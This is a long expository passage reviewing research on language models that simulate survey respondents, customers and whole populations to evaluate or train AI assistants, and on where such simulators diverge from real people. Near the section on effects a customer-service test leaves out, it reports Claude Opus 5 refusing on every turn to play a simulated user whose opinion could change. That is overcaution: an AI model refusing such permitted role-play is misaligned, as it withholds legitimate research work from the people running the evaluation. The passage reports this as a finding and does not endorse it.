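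*SimBench*, a set of tests for simulators, avoids this problem by asking assistant models for percentages directly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, from political attitudes to moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. They measured the distance between the real distribution P and the predicted distribution Q as the *total variation distance*, or TVD. This is half the sum of the differences between the two percentages for each answer. The score compares this distance with that of a uniform distribution U, which gives every answer an equal share:

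S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a uniform prediction scores 0. To keep the score stable, the published results use a dataset's average distance from the uniform distribution as the denominator.

Pew's question about abortion shows how much harder it is to match the full distribution of answers than the overall split. Among real adults, 23% chose legal in all cases, 37% legal in most, 28% illegal in most and 11% illegal in all. The Claude twins' figures were 13%, 49%, 37% and 0%. The two "legal" answers total 60% for people and 62% for the twins, which is very close. But the twins' full distribution is 21 points from the real one, farther than if each answer had simply been assigned 25%, which would be 15.5 points away. The twins therefore score about −35 on the single-question formula.

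Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. All of these models are now old, and scores rose with model size within each family, so newer models may do better. Giving a model more time to reason did not meaningfully improve its score. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, scored 8.5, which was better than the base version of Llama but worse than the ordinary assistant version, which scored 16.6.

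Hu and colleagues also found that assistant training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the assistant versions did worse than the base models. Assistant training rewards a model for finding a single good response, which suits consensus questions but fails where no single answer is typical.

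Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) states that asking for percentages generally gives more accurate estimates than generating answers one person at a time, but Pew wanted each simulated person to have a complete and consistent set of answers. Conversational training also needs individual simulated users, so that the assistant has someone to reply to.

### Predicting one particular person

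A simulated population could have the right range of opinions and still assign them to the wrong people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, which are simulations of specific people. The researchers made each twin by putting a person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other traits into a prompt. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 of these people and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article.

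For each outcome, *accuracy* was 1 minus the average distance between the person's and the twin's answers, measured as a fraction of the answer scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the difference between its score and the full twins' score was not statistically significant.

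The full twins did better on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for the demographic versions and 0.08 for the model with no personal information. The extra data made the twins only slightly better at reproducing how people's answers ranked against each other.

Earlier evaluations had produced much higher numbers, partly because they measured something else. In the first version of their interview study, Park and colleagues calculated correlation across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. Suppose a simulator gives everyone the same answers, with strong support for clean water and weak support for higher parking charges. Most people also rate clean water above parking charges, so its answers would correlate well with theirs. But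 they would not show which people care more about parking than their neighbours do.

Another common adjustment divides the simulator's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (twin's match with the person) / (person's match with their own earlier answers).

Dividing a twin's accuracy by people's retest consistency allows for the fact that people change some of their own answers when they repeat a survey. For the combined prompt in the current version of the interview study, the ratio is 72.8 / 79.5, or 0.92. But demographic facts alone give 60.4 / 79.5, or 0.76, so most of a high ratio may come from things any simulator could guess. A more informative measure is the share of the gap between demographics and retest consistency that the twin closed, which is (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or about 65%.

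That is still a much larger gain from personal data than Peng and colleagues found. This may be partly because the interviews already contained or implied many of the answers, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately tested people on new material. An AI system in training also produces new material, so their result is probably the better guide to how a twin would react to that system's output.

### How the same simulator can succeed and fail

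The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because a treatment effect is a difference, and errors shared by both sides cancel. Suppose that 34% of real people support a policy without a message and 36% support it after reading one. A simulator that predicts 46% and 50% is wrong by at least 12 points each time, as bad as the average error in Pew's polls. But it predicts a 4-point increase instead of a 2-point one, which is the right direction and twice the real size, much like GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study. The errors cancel only if the simulated people stay the same when the message changes, and *user drift*, an unintended change in who they are, can prevent this.

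A model can also predict people's average answers when it can't predict individual ones. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each item in two new personality questionnaires before 600 people completed them. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 and 0.85. A model can achieve this using information about which statements most people agree with or reject, without any information about a particular respondent.

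Abdel Haq and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice between two lives better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by always siding with the majority. If 70% of people prefer life A, a model that always chooses A will be right about 70% of them, while two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Such a model would be a poor stand-in for the other 30%. The researchers claim only that GPT-5.4's choices contain information about typical preferences, not that they reproduce the range of human responses or the preferences of particular individuals.

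Simulating more people does not fix an error that all the simulated people share. The average answer of the twins in Peng and colleagues was about 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. The researchers estimate that the average from a sample of roughly ten real people would be about as accurate. In training, simulating ten thousand people instead of one thousand would make the estimate of R(a), the average reward, more stable but no closer to the truth.

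### A perfect ranking with every effect doubled

In an invented example, an assistant encourages people to book a health check by sending one of five messages. Each message's effect is the number of percentage points it adds to the booking rate. The simulator ranks the messages in the correct order but predicts twice the true effect for each. The developer subtracts a 3-point penalty from Message E's score because it works by frightening people.

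| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect | Real effect after penalty | Predicted effect after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Without the penalty, the doubling doesn't change which message is chosen. The correlation between predicted and actual effects is exactly 1, and E ranks first on both. Methods that learn only which of two messages is better would receive the same data as if the predictions were right. GRPO would also be unaffected, because it normally subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor of two.

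With the penalty, the choice changes. D is really the best message, by 4 points to 3, but the simulator scores E higher, by 9 to 8, because it doubles the benefit and leaves the penalty unchanged. The same error can occur whenever a reward combines simulated reactions with something on a fixed scale, such as the cost of a message, a safety score or ratings from real users. Developers also commonly penalise a policy for moving too far from the original model, and doubled rewards would weaken the effect of that penalty unless the training method rescales them.

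Decisions that depend on a threshold can also go wrong. If the developer wants to contact people only when a message raises bookings by at least 5 points, the simulated results would lead them to approve C, D and E, although only E has an effect that large. A developer who knew that the simulator doubled every effect could halve its estimates, but learning this requires results from people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies ways to use model predictions alongside human results rather than replace them.

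Real overestimates are also less regular than in this example. Suppose the predictions for A, B and C stay the same, but the simulator predicts 11 for D and 10 for E. The predicted total is still about double the real one, and the correlation is 0.89, slightly above the figure in the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues. Yet even without a penalty, training would favour D and lose a third of the achievable benefit. A simulator can have a high correlation across many messages and still be wrong about the best one, and training concentrates on whichever message the simulator ranks first.

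Compressed variance may do little harm if the reward depends only on the average reaction and the simulator gets that average right. It matters more when a developer wants to avoid a reply that pleases most people but badly upsets one in twenty. If the simulated population contains nobody who would be upset, the reply looks safe, and sampling more responses from that population will not reveal the problem.

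### From stated intentions to behaviour

Most of this evidence is about what people say rather than what they do. A survey experiment can show that a message makes people more willing to book a health check, but many people who say they will book one never do. The table is based on a simulator that predicts actual bookings. A simulator trained on surveys would predict intentions instead, and the message that most increases intentions may not lead to the most bookings.

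The models that Hu and colleagues tested were best at simulating attitudes and self-descriptions, and worse at simulating risky choices and responses to moral dilemmas. Even the tasks about choices were mostly questions about what people would do in a hypothetical situation.

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, so their results come closest to the outcomes a developer would want to reward. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which a language model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion*, describing the same line of research, notes that performance was very uneven, and worse for studies on gender and studies outside the West. Because these experiments were published, the model may have seen some of the results during training. The model also only had to choose among possible findings for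 a whole study, which is much easier than predicting whether a particular person will act on a particular message.

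## How simulated users differ from real people talking to an AI

Survey experiments measure reactions to a message written in advance. In a conversation, a simulated user who is slightly too patient or too well informed can change everything that follows. To measure how simulated users differ from real people, researchers give both the same tasks with the same AI.

### A customer-service test with people as the customers

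Most of these comparisons use *τ-bench* (2024), a set of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for a retailer and 50 for an airline. The AI under test is an *agent*, which means it can act as well as talk. It looks up and changes records in a database while following the company's rules. The user, normally played by a language model, has private instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if the shop has no keyboard with clicky switches. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent mentioned any facts the user needed, such as the size of a refund. The agent either passes or fails.

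Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the user instead of a simulator. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and divided them into three groups. Each group worked through all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, mostly general-purpose models, plus four fine-tuned to imitate people. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. *Sim2Real gap* is a robotics term for the difference between results in simulation and in reality.

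The human participants played customers and lost nothing if an order went wrong. The researchers kept only conversations that an AI judge considered adequately role-played. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This filter may have removed some careless or confused users. If so, real customers would be harder to imitate than the people in the study.

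### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarise a simulator's closeness to people in the *User-Sim Index* (USI), an average of six scores out of 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + E) / 6.

- D1 is communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- D2 is how much information the user gives, and how early.
- D3 is clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
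- D4 is the reaction to errors, including frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- ECE, the *expected calibration error*, is the difference in how often the agent succeeds.
- E is how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

The first four scores each average several measures. If a measure has the value M for simulated users and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

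For example, 29.0% of people's messages had fewer than three words, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o therefore scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7, on that measure.

To calculate the ECE, the researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty. For each group, they take the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. They then average these differences across the groups, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. E is 100 × (1 − the average difference between the two sets of ratings), with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

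The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. It was weakest on communication style, where it scored 45.1 and the groups of people scored 87.4.

The index has limitations too. Its behavioural scores compare averages, so a population in which everyone is polite in 15% of their messages could score as well as a realistic mix of polite and curt people. Many of the measures also rely on word lists and simple patterns; for example, they count "please" as politeness and a dash as a sign of formal writing.

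### Customers who are too easy to help

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, so the participant tried a username, and later could not say which order they meant. The return took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the request in full sentences and volunteered that it did not remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately, and the conversation took three turns.

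Overall, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. UserLM, the simulator that learned from the human side of real chats, included 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people included 2.6. In some conversations, it also introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of acting as the user.

People became irritated when the agent made mistakes, and they made accusations more often than any simulator did. After the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the participant just wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help and suggested adding bags to another booking in the meantime. It switched to an alternative request in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

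Zhou and colleagues describe the result as an "easy mode" for agents. An agent trained with these simulated customers would get little practice at asking for missing details or recovering from its own errors when a customer is annoyed. But some simulators were unrealistic in the other direction, making the tasks harder than people did. Agents succeeded less often with all four models fine-tuned to imitate people than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

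### Ratings that are too generous

The researchers also had the models that simulated users rate the same conversations the participants had rated. GPT-5.1's average rating of how human-like the agent seemed was 1.11 steps higher than people's, on a three-option scale from "no" to "yes". Its average rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 steps higher, on a five-option scale. If the model inflated all ratings by the same amount, the inflation would cancel out when comparing two agents, but ratings already near the top of a short scale have little room to rise when an agent improves.

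GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task, and the database check was stricter still. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Participants could not see the database, so they may have missed real errors. The check can also reject a reasonable solution that the task's designers did not anticipate. The success rates in these studies therefore measure whether the agent did what the designers specified, which is only loosely related to whether customers were satisfied.

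### More capable models are not reliably better users

Zhou and colleagues found that OpenAI models with higher general capability tended to have a higher USI, but they found no reliable relation between capability and USI in other model families. In a smaller test with a different agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 79.1 and the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.6.

Later models have not closed the gap. Phan and colleagues calculated the index, without its ratings component, for models released in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.3, compared with 91.8 between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 76.4 on the same five components in the earlier study, so GPT-5.5 was hardly any closer to people, although the two studies used different agents. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models play users poorly more because of their assistant training than because they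 lack ability.

### Whom the simulated customer resembles

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the retail tasks to study how results depend on the simulator and on the people it simulates. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between testing two versions of an agent could mistake this difference of almost 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

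To compare simulated customers with real people, the researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. With simulated customers, the agent had failed all five attempts at the hardest level and had always succeeded at the easiest. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each, and most groups had about 40 people.

With the American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded in simulation. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts. Chance probably explains part of the first result, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

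The errors were larger for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and in 39.4% of conversations with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was almost 19 points, though the researchers could recruit only 22 people for one of the two groups. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. However, because all the speakers of one dialect were White and all the speakers of the other were Black, the study cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

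Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rate was 50% overall because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level. That rate was a good forecast for White speakers of Standard American English but far too high for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

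Changing the simulator's prompt tended to reduce the error for one group and increase it for another. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave it a typical name and city from each country, the error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. A developer without human data couldn't tell which of these changes had helped.

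### Pushing back on the wrong things

The participants in both studies had no personal stake. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) instead used conversations people had with ChatGPT for their own purposes. The main analysis covers 1,777 cases in which a user stated a position and the assistant clearly agreed or disagreed with it. Simulators wrote their own version of the user's next message, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message disputed what the assistant had said. The assistant's position was also judged for correctness.

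The table gives the share of messages that disputed the assistant's answer, for real users and for the main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

| Assistant's answer | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Disagrees with the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agrees with the user, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Agrees with the user, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

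Real users responded mostly to whether the assistant agreed with them, whereas Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, so it often attacked the position it was supposed to hold. In one case, the assistant endorsed part of a user's argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user repeated the claim, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

In an example from Phan and colleagues, other models also pointed out a mistake that a real user didn't mention. An assistant told someone learning English that it had corrected missing commas, but it hadn't added any. The real learner thanked it. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the learner, all three pointed out the inconsistency.

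These results complicate the earlier evidence that simulators seldom object. Luna and three of the other four simulators that Huang tested pushed back more often than people did. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, responded to disagreement about as strongly as real users did, but pushed back far too much overall. Huang had not planned the analysis of correctness in advance, and it relies on language models' opinions about who was right. With a second judge, Luna showed the same pattern, but real users responded somewhat more to correctness than the table suggests.

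Luna's simulated users objected just as often when the assistant agreed with them as when it disagreed (27.1% in both cases). Real users objected after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. Training with Luna would therefore hide some of the approval that people give to flattery. An assistant trained this way might be more honest, but its developer would have a false idea of how users will react to it.

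Giving a simulator examples of real messages mainly improves its style. When Huang showed Luna how real users had replied in similar situations, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to theirs, but it still objected as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar problem in short conversations about the board game Othello. Fourteen examples of human messages raised the simulator's stylistic similarity to people from 0.88 to 0.97, but the simulated players still cited exact board positions more often than people did. The assistant also became less likely to give the right answer when people thought aloud, but more likely to when simulated players did.

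### The same success rate with different behaviour

In October 2026, Phan and colleagues published a comparison of current models with simulators built specifically to simulate users, including their own, MIMESIS. Their agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4% of the customer-service tasks when one of three frontier models played the customer. They report a success rate of 63.6% with real users. The rates with the purpose-built simulators were all within 10.3 percentage points of that figure.

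The frontier models' error may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Phan and colleagues appear to have reused human results from Zhou and colleagues, who also reported 63.6%, but with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. The two papers' other human reference scores match too. GPT-5.5 might succeed with more than 63.6% of real people, in which case the frontier models would be less far off and some of the purpose-built simulators would be making the tasks too hard.

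Even a correct success rate would not show that the simulated customers behave like real ones. The larger version of MIMESIS had a calibration error of 6.9 points, slightly less than the 8.1 points measured between groups of people. But its communication style scored 51.8, lower than GPT-5.5's 55.2 and much lower than the 87.4 measured between people.

A simulated customer can fail a task by behaving in a way the real customer did not. In one task, the customer is a private person who wants to change an order to the cheapest desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then provided them and made the change. GPT-5.5, simulating the same customer, gave both details as soon as the agent asked. The larger MIMESIS model kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer to someone else. Across many tasks, failures from too much reluctance can offset successes from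 too much cooperation, so the total can look realistic. Grouping tasks by difficulty catches some of these errors, but they can still cancel out within a group.

The causes of failure matter for training because they determine what the agent learns to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. An agent that learns from simulated failures will therefore mostly practise avoiding its own mistakes, and will get less practice at noticing that a customer has misread something or forgotten half of the request.

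### Effects that a customer-service test leaves out

Evidence from other settings is more limited. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o in a test of software that learns a person's preferred writing style over repeated interactions. GPT-4o did not simulate the participants accurately because its writing and judgement showed signs of bias and lacked depth. The study is small and the model is old, but it covers a task that depends on taste, which a database check cannot measure.

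In the customer-service tasks, the user's goal is fixed before the conversation begins, and the test ends with a changed order or booking. But many of a chat assistant's possible effects are on the user, who may adopt a false belief, stop trusting their own judgement or begin to rely on the assistant for comfort. None of these changes would appear in the company's database, and some would take months to develop. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, the question closest to measuring them was whether people would use the agent again. A yes probably indicates good service from a retailer, but for a companion chatbot it could also indicate dependence. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not assess effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

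A model asked to simulate a person whose opinion can change may refuse the role, which leaves no behaviour to compare with a real person's. In one of the environments that Phan and colleagues used to test agents, the simulated user starts with an assigned opinion, hears arguments against it and reports whether its opinion has changed. In the failures they analysed, Claude Opus 5 refused to play this user on all 672 turns. The environment recorded each refusal as no change of opinion, so every agent scored zero however persuasive its arguments were.

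## Simulating a population rather than a person

A customer-service test puts one user in front of one AI, and the reward R(a) averages many such separate responses. As with the side street jammed by a navigation app, an average of this kind misses what happens when people copy, warn or compete with one another. Write Y for everything a whole population does after the AI's output a. The reward becomes

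R(a) = the average of u(Y), over simulated runs of the population.

An *agent-based model* produces Y by simulating many individuals who act on one another. The method goes back to the early 1970s, when the economist Thomas Schelling showed that households with only a mild preference for similar neighbours could sort themselves into segregated districts. Such a model needs a realistic mix of people, and it has to represent how they influence one another, how their combined behaviour changes their situation, and how long these changes take.

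### An office decides whether to follow an AI's advice

Suppose an AI assistant advises 100 colleagues to switch to a new calendar app. A simple agent-based model of the office has four parts:

- The *state*, sᵢ(t), is 1 if person i has switched by day t and 0 otherwise.
- The *interaction network* records who can see whom. Here, everybody sees everybody.
- The *update rule* gives person i a threshold θᵢ. They switch on the next day if at least θᵢ of the colleagues they can see have already switched, and nobody switches back.
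- The *aggregate*, A(t), is the share of the office that has switched by day t.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. On day 1, the person with threshold 0 follows the advice without needing to see a colleague do so. On day 2, the person with threshold 1 sees one colleague using the app and joins in. One more person joins each day, so everybody has switched by day 100. If the reward is the share of people who have switched, it should be 1, but a simulator that modeled each person in isolation would find only one willing person and set it at 0.01. The reward also depends on when it is measured, and on day 10 it would be only 0.10.

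Now suppose the simulator gives one person a threshold of 1 when it is really 2. In the real office, the first person switches and nobody follows.

| Office | Thresholds | Average threshold | People who finally switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| Real | 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Everyone close to average | 50 for all | 50.00 | 0 |

The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978, using a riot as his example rather than a calendar app. When simulated people are too alike, as they were in the survey comparisons, the simulation may leave out the unusual people who start a cascade. The last row shows what can happen as a result.

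Some populations are less fragile. If ten people have a threshold of 0 and the other 90 have thresholds from 1 to 90, everyone switches within ten days, and an error of one in any single threshold wouldn't change the final result. The result also depends on who sees whom. If the original 100 people worked in ten separate teams of ten and saw only their own team, adoption could never spread beyond the team of the person who started it.

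### Eight versions of the same music market

Social influence also makes real outcomes differ between populations that start out alike. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) demonstrated this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

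Song rankings differed between the worlds. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in these worlds than in the independent group. Quality still had some effect, since the songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well.

Even a perfect simulator of each visitor could not have predicted which song would win in a given world. It could only have estimated each song's chances, which takes many runs. If an AI's message sets off a cascade 30% of the time, an estimate of that rate from five runs will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, and one from 100 runs by about 5. The same randomness makes simulations hard to test, because the real events happened only once, and a simulation can match them by luck or miss them despite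 having the right probabilities.

### Language models as the agents

A weakness of using a threshold rule to train an AI is that the rule doesn't connect the wording of a message to the 100 thresholds, so a person has to supply new ones for every message. A language-model agent can instead choose an action based on the message's wording, its own persona and memory, and what the other agents have done.

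Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe a general system for such simulations, released in September 2026. Each step follows the same cycle:

Bₜ = f(P, Eₜ) and Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, Bₜ).

P is the population, Eₜ is its environment at step t, and Bₜ is what everybody does. The function f computes people's decisions, and g computes how those decisions change the environment. f can be a threshold rule, a language model or a mixture of the two. The system can also replay a run up to a chosen step, then continue it with and without an intervention such as a media campaign. The two branches share a past, so a developer could use them to compare two outputs from an AI.

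In a study of residential segregation in Chicago, the system uses 19,235 weighted agents to represent 2,654,858 residents in 781 census tracts. At each of 15 steps, it applies any scheduled events, such as a new transit station, and gives each household a description of its surroundings. The household decides whether to stay or move to a particular tract. The system carries out the moves and updates the make-up of the tracts, which the households see at the next step.

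One run takes about 275,000 calls to a language model and 350 million input tokens, even though households of the same type in the same tract share a call. At that rate, comparing eight candidate outputs with 100 runs each would take 220 million calls for a single training step.

To test the simulation, Zhang and colleagues started from the 2010 census and moved 15% of households at random. They measured segregation with the *dissimilarity index*, the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be spread evenly. The random moves lowered the index for Black and White residents from 0.835 to 0.716. After 15 steps the agents had raised it to 0.782, reversing a little over half of the drop. This was easier than producing the pattern from scratch, because most of it was still in place. The researchers had also built in limits on moving, and without them segregation overshot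 the census figures. A version of Schelling's rule with no language model reached 0.788, slightly closer to the census figure. The language-model agents did better than the simple rules only when the researchers looked at three pairs of racial groups together.

The forecasting results are mixed. In one study, 300 simulated firms answered the monthly survey behind an index of American manufacturing. Over the 32 months after the language model's knowledge cutoff, their average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming no change from the previous month. They predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, against 51.7% for market forecasts, a difference of about two months out of the 32. A simulation of consumer confidence beat the best statistical method more clearly, with an average error of 2.74 against 3.53, but the test covered only three months, and the simulation's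 forecasts blend in the previous month's official figure. A simulation of the German car market matched brand shares to within half a percentage point on average, but the researchers had calibrated it to the same registration data.

Using language models for only the most influential people takes less computation than using them for everyone. In simulations of three social-media movements, language models played 300 influential users while simple rules updated the opinions of 700 others. This combination matched the real course of opinion better than the rules alone in all 15 comparisons. However, the 300 could influence the 700 but could not respond to them.

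Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how much a prompted persona's decisions differ from a real person's. They also say that a comparison between two simulated branches holds only under the model's assumptions, because one of the two futures never happened.

Small details in an agent's description can greatly change how it behaves in a simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but some were written as a paragraph and others as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about as large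 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. The format also affected GPT-5.2's play against fixed opponents, so part of the gap may come from the description itself rather than from players reacting to one another.

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social-media users with fixed opinions. When like-minded users were slightly more connected to each other at the start, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. This sensitivity may be realistic, because societies with different networks should behave differently. But a developer who doesn't know the real network can't tell which result applies. Other choices, such as how many past rounds the users could remember, made no significant difference.

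### Which traits go together

A simulated population can match the real one on every trait taken separately and still have the wrong combinations of traits. Suppose half of a town lives alone and half readily trusts AI advice. The share with both traits could be anything from 0% to 50%. If an AI companion mainly harms people with both traits, the amount of harm that shows up in a simulation depends on how many of the simulated people have both. Statisticians call the separate percentages *marginal distributions* and the frequencies of the combinations the *joint distribution*.

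Zhang and colleagues use *iterative proportional fitting*, which repeatedly adjusts the weight of each person in a sample until the totals for age, income and so on match those of the target population. This preserves the sample's relations between traits. If trust in AI and living alone are correlated differently among social-media users than in the town, the adjusted population will differ from the town in the same way.

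The largest collection of simulated people belongs to Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, who generated 8.3 billion personas, roughly one for every person alive. A full record has 1,290 traits. For synthetic people, a program draws the traits one at a time, each with probabilities that depend on certain earlier ones:

p(x) = the product, over traits i = 1 to 1,290, of p(xᵢ | the traits that xᵢ depends on).

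For example, education depends on age, and English proficiency depends on first language and region. The researchers added a dependency only where a source reported it, so a relation nobody has measured will be missing unless other traits happen to produce it. They released about a million of the records, chosen to approximate published figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence. They matched these four distributions separately and do not claim that the combinations are representative.

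MatrAIx resembles a population only in the mix of personas it contains. Each persona tries a product or answers a survey alone, so reactions can't cascade from one persona to another. The paper's main evaluation consists of 18,189 trials, so it left nearly all of the 8.3 billion personas unused.

In the paper's most prominent result, agents behaved as assigned in 91.5% of 400 trials. Each trial gave an agent a persona that had one of ten habits, such as using emoji, jokes or technical jargon, or the opposite of that habit. Claude Opus 4.8 played the personas and also judged whether the habit appeared, with no human labels. GPT-5.6 scored 79% on the same test. Both models had trouble with unflattering traits. In the tests with desktop apps, for example, Claude stayed polite in all five trials that called for rudeness.

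This test measures whether an agent follows a description, without comparing its behaviour to a real person's. Someone who describes themselves as polite may still be curt with a chatbot that has lost their order, and an agent that stayed polite would pass the test but misrepresent that customer. Li and colleagues say their experiments do not show that the personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do.

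### When the total is right and the individuals are wrong

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, could check both levels because they had data from people who had played the same game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The people had played on two networks, a regular grid of 625 players and an uneven network of 604. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and players earned nothing otherwise. The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the grid and continued with the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4.

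Cooperation fell early and then levelled off among both people and agents. The agents cooperated somewhat less, 29% of the time on the grid compared with 37% for people, and 31% compared with 41% on the uneven network. Some of the agreement between agents and people arises because the researchers had picked the model for its match to the human total.

Individual behaviour matched less well. On the grid, cooperation rates varied less between agents than between people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points. The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours. When an agent had just defected, the relation between its neighbours' cooperation and its next choice was the reverse of the human one. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought the simulation closer to people in some respects but did not correct the reactions to neighbours.

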